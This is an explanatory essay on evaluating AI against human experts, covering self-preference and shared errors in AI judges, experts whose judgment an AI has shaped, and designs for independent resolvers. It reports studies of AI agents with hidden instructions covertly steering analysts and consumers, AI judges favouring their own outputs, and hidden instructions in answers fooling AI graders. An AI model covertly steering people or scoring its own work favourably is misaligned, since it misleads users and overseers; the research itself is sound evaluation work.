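This finding calls for caution because the two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points per answer, more than twice the gap allowed within an "equal" pair. When scores are this imprecise and a strong model's answer gets the same score as a weak model's, the strong model's answer is probably slightly better than its score. A strong judge that picks its own answer from such a pair may therefore be choosing correctly rather than favouring itself.

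Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce self-preference by changing only the prompt. They had the judge compare the two answers on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, instead of giving an overall verdict. This cut self-preference by 31.5% on average.

Models that judge image captions show the effect too. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models each caption 4,500 images and then score all 54,000 captions, once with human-written captions for reference and once without. They adjusted for how strict each judge was and how good each model's captions were, and found that all 12 models favoured their own captions in both settings. GPT-4o's bias was among the weakest. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a perfect score to one of its own captions that described some wood as beehives and included a beekeeper who wasn't there. Most of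 the other judges marked that caption down.

The best-controlled test, though, found almost no favouritism. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing from the task. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models then rated all 300 selections on a scale of 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection about half the time, against 10% by chance.

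Seven of the ten models rated their own selections higher than those of the other models, GPT-5.5 by 0.86 points and Claude by 0.51. But most judges agreed on which models had chosen well. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06. This fits a 2026 estimate they cite, in which Roytburg and colleagues attribute about 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty on hard questions.

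A good part of the self-preference reported in the literature is therefore probably an artefact of better answers and weak judges. However, choosing story elements is very different from triage, where the hospital's AI would be rereading its own reasoning about a patient, in its own style and with its own mistakes.

### Four ways to favour the same side

An AI judge can favour an AI's answers because it recognises its own text, prefers a familiar style, is related to the model that wrote them, or makes the same mistakes as that model. These causes need different remedies.

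AI judges can favour an answer they are told is their own, even when it isn't. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told each judge that a selection was "your own selection" or came from "another language model", and half of the time this was false. Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9, whoever had made them, and those labelled as another model's averaged about 4.5. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own. A hospital that asks its AI to compare "your answer" with "the doctor's answer" supplies the label itself, and can easily leave it out.

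A judge can favour text in its own style without believing that it wrote the text. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) suggest that judges favour text to which they assign a high probability, as they usually do to their own. Chen and colleagues tested the role of style by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same lively manner. The 8-billion-parameter Llama's DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and the 70-billion-parameter version's fell from 3.3 to 1.4. The rewriting barely changed the answers' content, so style accounted for over half of the measured bias in both models.

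An AI judge may also favour models related to it. In Koyama and colleagues' study, four models built on Alibaba's Qwen mostly rated one another's captions higher than the adjusted scores would predict. LLaVA-1.5, an open image model, favoured two of its successors, which had inherited parts of its training. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also favoured each other, though they come from different companies in different countries, so having different developers is weak evidence that two models are unrelated. Koyama and colleagues can't say why these two favoured each other, because the developers don't disclose enough about the training data.

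Shared errors involve no favouritism at all. If two models have learned the same wrong rule about chest pain, one will honestly mark the other's wrong answer as correct. Suppose the hospital gives its 180 disputes to another company's model, which is right 90% of the time, like the AI and the expert, and has no preference for anyone's style. The AI was right in 90 disputes and wrong in 90. What the new judge decides depends on how many of the AI's mistakes it would also make:

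| Share of the AI's mistakes that the judge also makes | Correct AI answers upheld | Wrong AI answers upheld | Disputes the AI wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 81 of 90 | 9 of 90 | 90 (50%) |
| 50% | 85 of 90 | 45 of 90 | 130 (72%) |

When the judge's errors are independent of the AI's, they cancel out and the two sides tie, as they should. But an unbiased judge that shares half its mistakes with the AI gives the AI 72% of the disputes, nearly as many as the AI gave itself.

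Using another company's model as the judge means it won't recognise the answers as its own, provided nobody labels them. This should also weaken the preference for a familiar style, though some studies find that models prefer AI-written text in general. It doesn't help with mistakes that both models learned from the same medical literature. Rewriting the answers in a neutral style doesn't help with those either, because it leaves the wrong conclusion in place.

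Adding more judges has the same limit. Koyama and colleagues combined five models into a panel that showed almost no self-preference and matched human ratings about as well as the best single judge. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to pull each judge towards the consensus of all ten, which raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81. Both methods rely on different biases cancelling out. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges share a bias, the consensus will contain it and the correction may reinforce it.

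Peer review offers some evidence of how similar AI judges' views are. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms that people and AIs had made of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Two AI reviewers of the same paper overlapped on 21.0% of their criticisms, compared with 3.1% for two human reviewers. Reviewers who look for the same things are also likely to miss the same problems, although these figures measure shared criticisms rather than shared mistakes.

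### AI reviews against paid experts

All four mechanisms bear on the Harvard study in which AI peer reviews beat those of well-paid experts. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) uses 124 drafts that academics had submitted to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to write constructive reviews before a paper goes to a journal. Ten drafts had two human reviews each, for a total of 134. The human reviews were unusually good, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated theirs as high or very high quality.

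Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each draft under two conditions. In one it had only the manuscript and the human reviewers' instructions, and in the other it had a purpose-written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, the AI judge, compared each AI review with the human one in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

The AI review won all 132 pairs that produced a winner, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). In the other two, GPT-5.5 changed its choice when the order of the reviews changed. GPT-5.5 had ranked the reviews without seeing the manuscripts, so King and Worthington repeated the comparison with the full manuscripts. Dolan reports that the AI review then won at least 132 of the 134 pairs, and the human review never won.

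The judge was OpenAI's model and the AI reviews came from Anthropic's, so the judge could not have been recognising its own writing. To test whether it preferred AI prose in general, King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. The AI reviews still scored higher, and they also scored higher among reviews of similar length, as Turner (2026) notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*. Style and length therefore can't explain most of the result.

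They also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. Assessments found the claim wrong in 57 of 1,039 cases (5.5%) for AI reviews written without web search, and in 152 of 956 (15.9%) for human reviews. This is better evidence than the win rate, because polished writing can't make a false claim match the manuscript. But a claim counted as wrong only if the manuscript contradicted it, and claims that nobody could verify counted as free of error. A reviewer who wrongly says that a statistical method is unsuitable for this kind of data may contradict nothing in the manuscript.

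As a human check, three former journal editors each compared ten pairs of reviews without knowing that one review in every pair came from an AI. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments, or 87%. If the judgments are treated as independent, the 95% interval runs from about 69% to 96%. The editors clearly preferred the AI reviews, so the lead doesn't depend on AI judges favouring AI work.

The editors were less one-sided than GPT-5.5. If they had been as likely as GPT-5.5 to favour the AI reviews, they would have picked four or more human reviews in only about one in a thousand such samples. A bias in GPT-5.5 towards AI reviews could explain part of that gap. So could the editors' inconsistency, since a less consistent judge ends up closer to 50% whatever its preferences.

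However, the editors hadn't read the manuscripts, so they could tell which review looked more thorough and useful but not which was right about the paper. Their judgments therefore barely test for errors that Claude and GPT-5.5 share. If Claude objected to a sound method because of a misconception GPT-5.5 had also learned, GPT-5.5 would count the objection in Claude's favour, even with access to the manuscript. An editor from another field might also find the objection convincing.

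Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, objects that a model generated the dimensions on which the AI judge compared the reviews, with no measure of how well they matched the dimensions people would choose. Expert reviewers did check them. Erz also sees strong signs that the human judges weren't specialists in the papers' subjects, but accepts that language models are excellent at reviewing papers.

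When specialists assess the criticisms, the results for AI and human reviewers are closer. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, scientists found that AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human reviewer, but that their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. Carnegie Mellon University, which runs its own AI reviewer, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. These results suggest that the size of the AI's lead depends on whether the judges know the field. They don't refute King and Worthington, who used a newer model and didn't pick out the best of several human reviewers for each paper.

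Planting known errors in papers makes it possible to score reviewers without relying on a judge's preferences. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, inserted one methodological or statistical flaw into each of 200 papers from leading journals and had four models review them. The best model caught 60.5% of the flaws and the worst 17.0%. These results can't show whether AI or human reviewers are better, because there are no human reviews of the same altered papers. Still, a review can look more useful than an expert's and miss the flaw that matters most.

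King and Worthington have strong evidence that readers find current AI reviews more useful than human ones, and that AI reviews misstate the manuscript less often. They didn't measure whether the papers improved, and their evidence on which reviewer is right about the science is much weaker.

### How much human checking an AI judge can save

A hospital that distrusts its AI judge but can't check every answer by hand could have the judge grade a large number of answers and have people grade a small random sample of them to measure the judge's error. Suppose the judge passes 94% of 10,000 answers. If its pass rate is 4 percentage points higher than people's on the 200 answers that both graded, the corrected estimate is 90%. On average, this correction removes the judge's bias, whether it comes from self-preference or shared errors.

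The correction is uncertain because it rests on only 200 answers, and this uncertainty limits how many human labels such methods can replace. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such method can cut the number of human labels by more than half, however many verdicts the judge supplies.

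The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. With unlimited AI verdicts, a task that would have taken *n* human labels takes

*n*(1 − ρ²)

Cutting the labels by half therefore requires a ρ² of 0.5, and a judge that is no better than the model can't reach it. An example with yes-or-no decisions shows why. Suppose an AI and its judge are each right on 90 of 100 decisions, and the judge marks an answer wrong whenever it would have answered differently. If they have no mistakes in common, the judge objects to 20 answers: the AI's 10 mistakes, and 10 correct answers that the judge itself gets wrong. Only half of its objections are right. Every mistake they share removes one correct objection and one false one, so the proportion never improves, while the judge catches fewer and fewer of the AI's errors:

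| Mistakes in common, out of 10 | Judge's objections | Correct objections | Human labels needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 556 |
| 1 (independent errors) | 18 | 9 | 610 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 802 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

After the correction, shared errors no longer distort the estimate, but they still prevent most of the reduction in labels. A judge that was right on 98 of 100 decisions and shared none of the AI's mistakes would reduce the number of labels needed from 1,000 to about 185, but a hospital with such a judge would do better to use it for the triage itself.

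In experiments on a general-knowledge exam and a set of chatbot conversations, Dorner and colleagues rarely saw savings above a factor of two, and only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones.

They also show that the correction can still be necessary when a judge is highly accurate. A judge that gives the correct verdict 90% of the time can still score a model up to 10 points too high or too low. Its ranking of two models is certain to be correct only if they are more than 20 points apart, and leading models usually differ by a few points at most.

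Scoring models against a judge's answers can even rank a weaker model above a better one. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. One model gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and a better model gets the same 80 plus 15 more. The weaker model scores 95% and the better one 85%, because each extra correct answer differs from the judge's and is marked wrong.

The proof assumes that every verdict is either right or wrong, that people label a random sample, and that the estimate must be correct on average whatever the judge's faults. A slightly weaker version of the limit holds when the judge can give graded scores. Stronger assumptions about the judge may further reduce the number of human labels needed. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), for example, incorporates the judge's rates of wrongly passing and wrongly failing answers into the estimate. The extra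 reduction is only as trustworthy as those rates, and an evaluator may know little about them when the model is new.

The limit probably applies to claims that an AI has become as accurate as experts, because a hospital testing such a claim will seldom have a judge that is clearly better than the AI. To estimate an accuracy of 90% to within 2 percentage points either way, the hospital would need about 860 human verdicts without an AI judge and at least 430 with one.

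Dorner and colleagues also treat the human labels as the truth. If the hospital's doctors read the AI's answers before giving their verdicts, the correction would remove the judge's bias but not any influence the AI's answers had on the doctors.

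## Experts whose judgment the AI has already shaped

An expert is *exposed* if they saw the AI's answer, or worked with the AI, before judging. Doctronic's clinicians were exposed because they had the AI's notes before they saw the patient. People who settle disputes can be exposed too. Either way, the AI and the experts may agree more often simply because the experts moved toward the AI's answer.

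### What exposure does to the scores

If an AI and an expert are each right on 85% of yes-or-no decisions and make independent errors, they agree on 745 out of 1,000 decisions and disagree on 255. If the expert sees the AI's answers first and adopts them in a random 40% of those disagreements, 102 of the expert's answers change and agreement rises from 74.5% to 84.7%.

The AI and the expert are equally accurate, so each is right in half of the disputes. On average, 51 of the changes correct a mistake and 51 introduce one, so the expert's expected accuracy stays at 85%.

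An AI that was always right would agree with this expert on 85% of decisions if the expert worked alone. An AI that is wrong 15% of the time gets almost the same score when the expert has been exposed to its judgment. Cohen's kappa doesn't remove this effect. If half the answers are yes, exposure raises the second AI's kappa from 0.49 to 0.69.

In practice, experts don't adopt answers at random. A good expert will accept more of the AI's correct answers than its wrong ones, which is the point of giving experts an AI. But the agreement rate is the same whichever answers the expert accepts:

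| AI answers the expert adopts | Agreement | Expert's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 85.0% |
| 102, half of them right | 84.7% | 85.0% |
| 102, all right | 84.7% | 95.2% |
| 102, all wrong | 84.7% | 74.8% |

Exposure can also create false convergence in accuracy. If the expert adopts the AI's answer in a share *q* of disputes, at random, the expected gap between their accuracies shrinks to

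(1 − *q*) × the real gap

This holds whichever of them is better, and whether or not their errors are independent. Suppose the hospital's AI is three points less accurate than its doctors. If the doctors adopt its answer in 40% of disputes, their accuracy falls, which shrinks the gap to 1.8 points and brings the AI within the hospital's two-point margin.

Experts who have seen the AI's reasoning distort the score in a different way. Suppose the doctors who settle the hospital's 180 disputes would, if they worked alone, decide half for the AI and half for the human expert. After reading the AI's reasoning, they adopt its answer in 40% of the disputes and judge the rest as before. The AI wins those 72 disputes and half of the other 108, for a total of 126. It then scores 7.2 points higher than an equally good expert, even though only people ruled on the disputes.

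### Anthropic's randomised trial

The 40% is an assumption. The most direct evidence of how far experts move comes from a trial described in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, which Anthropic published in October 2026. The researchers asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of working out what caused what, to analyse data with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The analysis was meant to help a fictional farming cooperative decide whether to extend an advisory service to all its farms or discontinue it. The cooperative's board would extend the service if it raised productivity by about 3–4%.

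The analysts had to make four analytical decisions and then a recommendation. Each of the five had two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options, and the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) gives the results for each analytical decision:

| Decision | Options | Analysts who followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
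| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Every farm equally, or larger producers more | 90% |
| Comparison method | Changes before and after enrolment, or a direct comparison with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | 81% |

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for its assigned option, without falsifying data, but it was allowed to change its mind if the evidence clearly supported the other option.

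Analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, but the agent didn't necessarily change that many, because an analyst who ignored it would still match a coin flip half the time. The result would fit the agent's lean settling 72% of the decisions and analysts matching it by luck in half of the other 28%. This agrees with the main estimate from Herdağdelen and colleagues, who found that analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative (95% interval 60 to 83 points).

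*Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, reports that the agent gave its view first in 77% of the decisions, and that in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Stating a preference first gave analysts only limited protection from the agent's influence. In the 38 cases where they did so, they switched sides 60% of the time if the agent disagreed and 6% if it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the material and writing a plan, then accepted the agent's objections to two parts of it.

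The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured discontinuing. The registered estimate of this effect was 17 percentage points and was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the earlier choices had already largely determined the answer, because each could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points. In an exploratory analysis, the four analytical leans alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

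Afterwards, the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices. In their answers, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's points, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent at all. About half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed every one of the agent's leans were about as confident as the rest (71 out of 100, compared with 73).

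It is easy to read too much into the 15% figure. The survey asked analysts why they had chosen one option over the other, and people who have accepted an argument will naturally repeat it without naming its source. The analysts also remembered most of their decisions accurately. They may have been persuaded, or they may just have gone along with the agent. Still, an evaluator who read only their explanations would usually have seen no sign that an AI had influenced them.

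### Why following the agent is not an error

Both options were defensible, so nobody can mark an analyst wrong for choosing the one the agent suggested. People consult colleagues partly to hear good arguments, and an analyst with no preference between two sound methods loses little by taking a suggestion.

The agent also seems to have prevented mistakes. Another 11 analysts did the task without AI, and blinded reviewers found serious errors in six of their analyses, compared with three of the 50 done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. 新智元 reports that the 11 chose to work without AI, so some of the difference may come from the analysts themselves rather than the agent.

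However, the analysts' choices were no longer independent evidence for scoring the AI. The agent's opinions came from a coin flip, so they couldn't reflect good judgment. Yet a developer who compared them with the analysts' final choices would report 86% agreement and a kappa of about 0.72.

In ordinary use, an agent's leans aren't random. When the researchers ran an agent without assigned leans, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Many analysts who use the same agent will therefore see arguments for the same options. Two experts who each choose between two methods at random agree half the time. If each instead has an 86% chance of following the same AI, they agree 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). The extra agreement looks like professional consensus, though neither expert has consulted the other. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that the researchers warn of such false consensus.

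Reviewers of AI-suggested labels pose the same problem. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, note that studies often use agreement between reviewers to measure quality, which may overstate quality when all the reviewers saw the same suggestions. Earlier research they cite found that errors in such labels are more systematic than the errors people make alone. When an AI is scored against these reviewers, any of its mistakes that they accepted count as correct.

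The trial probably overstates how far most experts would move in everyday work. The researchers told the agent to take a side, and it seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option. The trial used only one task, with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. A doctor who has triaged patients for 20 years may have firmer views. The researchers also registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started, which weakens the safeguard against choosing a convenient analysis later, but such a choice is unlikely to explain a 72-point effect.

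### Trials with known right answers

When a question has one correct answer, following an AI can be a mistake, and several trials have measured the harm. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in Lahore. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers. Each worked through six written cases and could consult an AI. For half of the physicians, the AI's advice was sound throughout. For the others, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. In one, the AI suggested the wrong neurological disease and cited a test result that the physicians had never received.

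Physicians given sound advice averaged 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning score, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The 11.6-point difference is an average over all six cases, only three of which contained flawed advice. If the flawed advice affected only those three, physicians scored about 23 points lower on them. The trial can't show whether the course helped, since everyone took it.

A 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues found a similar loss. They had 457 US clinicians assess cases of acute respiratory failure. When the clinicians saw systematically biased AI predictions, their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided baseline. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to help. Current models make fewer mistakes than the deliberately biased ones in these experiments, so the average loss in practice should be smaller. But when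 a doctor follows an AI's wrong answer, their agreement still looks like evidence that the answer is right.

People can also rate bad advice highly. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues gave 233 people advice on everyday problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker. Some of the AI advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse option. These advisers shifted preferences towards worse options by up to 38 points in the financial scenarios, yet between 76% and 87% of participants called them helpful. The choices were hypothetical, but the result is a good reason not to use satisfaction surveys to test whether an AI's influence was harmless.

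### When experts resist the AI

Experts sometimes give AI predictions too little weight relative to their own information, as Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found with radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The radiologists also failed to account for the overlap between their own information and the AI's. Goulas and colleagues (2026) found that graders treated a recommendation differently when it was labeled as coming from an AI, so the label itself can affect a judgment.

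These findings are compatible with Anthropic's. "Too little" means less weight than would have made the radiologists most accurate, which can still be enough to move their answers towards the AI's. If a hospital wants to compare the AI with its doctors, any weight they give its answers is a problem, even the weight that would produce the best diagnoses. Experts who reject an answer because it came from an AI also distort the comparison. They lower agreement and, if the answer was right, make themselves look worse than they are.

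Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI-suggested emissions figures against tables in company reports. Participants who were sceptical of AI found more errors and were more accurate. Paying participants for good performance had no consistent effect. When they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged, they accepted more wrong suggestions. A hospital that makes doctors write a note whenever they overrule the AI could therefore raise agreement with the AI just by adding work.

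Expertise seems to help as well, at least when there is an error to find. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Iqbal (2026) reports on 20 professionals who used the same AI agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output closely, but they finished less of the task.

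In Anthropic's trial, by contrast, neither experience nor self-rated expertise nor distrust of AI reliably reduced the agent's influence. This is probably because the agent's options were sound, so experts who checked them for mistakes found none and had no reason to reject them. Careful checking may therefore not keep an expert's answer independent on judgment calls.

### Sealed answers, exposure logs and comparison groups

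The simplest remedy is for experts to record their answers before they see the AI's. The hospital then scores only these first answers. It can also count how often the experts later change their minds, and in which direction.

The AI shouldn't see the expert's answer either, because it can raise agreement by repeating that answer. Bihorac describes a trial by researchers at Stanford and Microsoft in which 70 physicians worked through written cases, with either the physician or the AI giving the first opinion. Average reasoning scores were similar, at 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the physician did. In 58 exchanges that the researchers examined, the AI's answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, but the overlap was complete only 3% of the time when the AI went first.

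Sealed answers take time, because the expert has to work through every case without help first, and they don't necessarily improve the final decision. In another experiment, 48 physicians listened to heart sounds while an AI grew less reliable, and recording their own judgment first didn't raise their overall accuracy. A sealed answer is still useful for scoring the AI, since it shows what the expert thought before seeing the AI's answer for that case.

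Testing an expert without AI doesn't show what they would have thought if they hadn't spent months working with it. In a trial with medical students in China, researchers withdrew the AI tools and tested everyone on one difficult case a week later. The case was answered correctly by 14.4% of students who could ask an AI for answers from the start, 24.6% of those who had started with an AI that only prompted them to explain their reasoning, and 9% of those who had no AI. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that past use of AI can change unaided judgment, possibly for the better.

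A hospital can track some of this exposure by logging who saw which AI answer, and when. Asking the experts whether the AI influenced them is a poor substitute. The Transmitter recounts an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed both groups' valuations equally, but the students admitted the influence and the agents largely denied it. A log takes little expert time, but it will miss a conversation with a colleague who saw the AI's answer, or a doctor's use of a chatbot at home.

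A hospital can't tell from its log alone how much the AI changed its doctors' judgments. Doctors may consult the AI mainly on hard cases, where agreement would be low anyway, so comparing cases where they saw its answer with cases where they didn't could hide the effect. Anthropic's researchers could measure the agent's influence because they had assigned its leans at random. A hospital can do something similar by withholding the AI's answer on a random set of cases. If doctors agree with the AI on 74.5% of those cases and 84.7% of the rest, seeing its answer moved them to its side in a net 40% of the cases they would otherwise have disputed (10.2 points out of 25.5).

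A study would need about 240 unrelated cases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size. Detecting a smaller rise would take many more. On every withheld case, the doctor also loses whatever help the AI would have given.

Withholding the AI's answers case by case doesn't remove the effects of past use. Measuring those effects requires a comparison group of experts who work without AI throughout and who preferably haven't used it much before. The group also shows how judgments change for other reasons. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) found that 57 researchers' ratings of the same idea rose by 0.61 points over time. Without a comparison group, an evaluator could easily attribute a shift like that to the AI.

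This remedy is the hardest to carry out. Experts without recent AI experience are getting harder to find, and a baseline recorded before AI arrived becomes outdated. Anthropic's 11 unaided analysts made six serious errors, which also suggests that people can do worse work without AI. That is hard to justify when patients are waiting. A hospital can avoid that harm by giving the comparison group closed cases, with everything learned after the original decision removed from the file.

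## Designs that keep the AI from deciding its own case

A hospital that won't let its AI settle the 180 disputes has to find another resolver. The candidates differ in how independent they are of the AI, how much they cost and how many disputes they can reach:

| Resolver | Independence from the AI | Cost | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A later event | High, if the AI has no say in what counts as a yes | Low, but the wait can be long | Disputes whose outcome shows who was right |
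| A mechanical check, such as a laboratory test or a proof checker | High | Low, once someone has put the question in a form a machine can check | Few judgment calls |
| A panel of people who don't know whose answer is whose | High, though they may share the expert's mistakes | Minutes to days of expert time per case | Almost any dispute |
| A model from another developer | Partial, because models share mistakes | Very low | Almost any dispute |
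| The same model | None | Very low | Almost any dispute |

The most independent resolvers can settle the fewest disputes, so the hospital will need more than one. It should give each dispute to the highest resolver in the table that can settle it. If later events settle 40 disputes and laboratory tests settle another 20, the panel has 120 left to judge.

Models from other developers are a reasonable fallback when nobody will pay for a panel. In *OpenProblemBench* (2026), a test on open problems in theoretical science, four models from four companies each review an AI's finished answer without relying on the others' conclusions, and a model can report that it has too little evidence to judge. But AI graders can be manipulated. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, cites an experiment in which instructions hidden in an answer fooled graders that used a scoring checklist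 in an average of 56.9% of attempts.

If the model being scored is also the only available judge, its verdicts need a separate label. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) does this in a list of AI results on open mathematical problems. Some results have proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Others have passed only a review by the system's own models and are labeled "AI-proposed".

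### Thirty referees and ten unpublished problems

First Proof (2026), a project run by mathematicians, tests AI on research problems that people have solved but not yet published. For its third batch, thirty expert reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October 2026 to grade five systems' solutions to ten problems. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. The results appear in *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, and the models behind each system in First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026):

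| System | Models it used | Problems passed |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with others from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra alone | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |

A solution passed if the referees' average score for correctness was at least 0.5. They scored the writing and the credit given to earlier work separately, so a correct proof with poor citations could still pass. Wrong proofs could score below zero, while a blank or an openly partial answer scored zero. Siege left some problems blank, so its three passes don't mean it got seven wrong.

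The negative scores protect the referees' time. In the first batch, which had no formal grading, the models produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage" along with their correct proofs, according to the mathematician Daniel Litt in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Even with negative scores, thirty experts needed two days to grade at most 50 solutions in the third batch, which is more than a day of expert time per solution. By comparison, GPT-6 Astra's ten answers cost $36 in total.

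The referees didn't know which system had written which solution. In June, according to *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), solutions carried random animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, and only the editors knew which system was which. Even the people running the tests knew the systems only by letters, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. Two or three referees graded each solution. They could ask one another to clarify a mathematical point, but each had to reach their own judgment.

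Between its June and October batches, First Proof changed how it handled disagreements among referees. In June, the editors read the referees' reports and issued a single verdict. For example, when one referee called a solution essentially flawless and another wanted minor revisions, the editors chose minor revisions. In October, the verdict depended on the average of the referees' scores. This leaves less to the editors' discretion, but it can hide a serious split. A proof with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 passes just as one with two scores of 0.5 does, even though one referee thinks the first proof is nearly perfect and the other thinks it is nearly worthless. First Proof publishes the referees' reports, so readers can tell the two cases apart.

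The hospital could copy most of this, but First Proof graded only AI solutions, and its referees knew it. The code names kept referees from favouring one AI system over another, but the results couldn't show whether they were harder or easier on AI work than they would have been on a colleague's.

### Law professors judge their colleagues and two AIs

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) mixed human and AI answers. Sixteen contract-law professors from 14 US law schools wrote short answers to 40 questions that students might ask in office hours. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered the same questions. The professors then made 2,918 blind comparisons, which never included their own answers, and each time chose the answer they would rather give a student.

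When sixteen professors compared an AI's answer with a colleague's, they chose the AI's about 75% of the time. Each professor chose the AI's answer in at least 56% of comparisons. They flagged 3.5% of AI answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12.1% of their colleagues' answers.

To hide who wrote each answer, Salinas and colleagues told the AIs to match the usual length of professors' answers and standardised the formatting. They then tried to predict the winners from surface features such as length, structure and confident tone. The AIs won more often than these features predicted, so style probably doesn't account for the whole lead.

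The contest was still narrow. The professors did no research and aimed to spend no more than three minutes writing each answer, so the AIs beat only quick replies. Only 16 of the 60 invited professors took part. The verdicts were also preferences, and nobody scored the answers for legal accuracy, even when the question was simply what a case had held.

When two or more professors judged the same pair, they agreed about 77% of the time on policy questions and 65% on hypothetical cases. Two judges who each chose the AI three times in four, but otherwise picked at random, would agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Salinas and colleagues see evidence of a shared professional standard in every type of question, but by this rough calculation the evidence is much stronger for policy questions than for hypothetical cases, which are closer to the hospital's judgment calls.

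Salinas and colleagues then extended the ranking to newer models by replacing the professors as judges with an AI, Meta's Llama-4 Maverick. Maverick had matched the professors' majority about as well as the most typical professor did. Every AI in the extended ranking beat the professors, and Claude Opus 4.7 came first.

This extension loses the independence that made the original study valuable, because no professor judged the new models' answers. Maverick had predicted professors' choices among answers from 2025, but that doesn't establish that it can tell which of two stronger answers is better. In *QEDBench* (2026), which compares AI and human grading of university mathematics, Maverick inflated its average scores by up to 0.36, a large error on a scale where the best model's proofs averaged 0.91. Maverick may judge legal answers more accurately than mathematical proofs.

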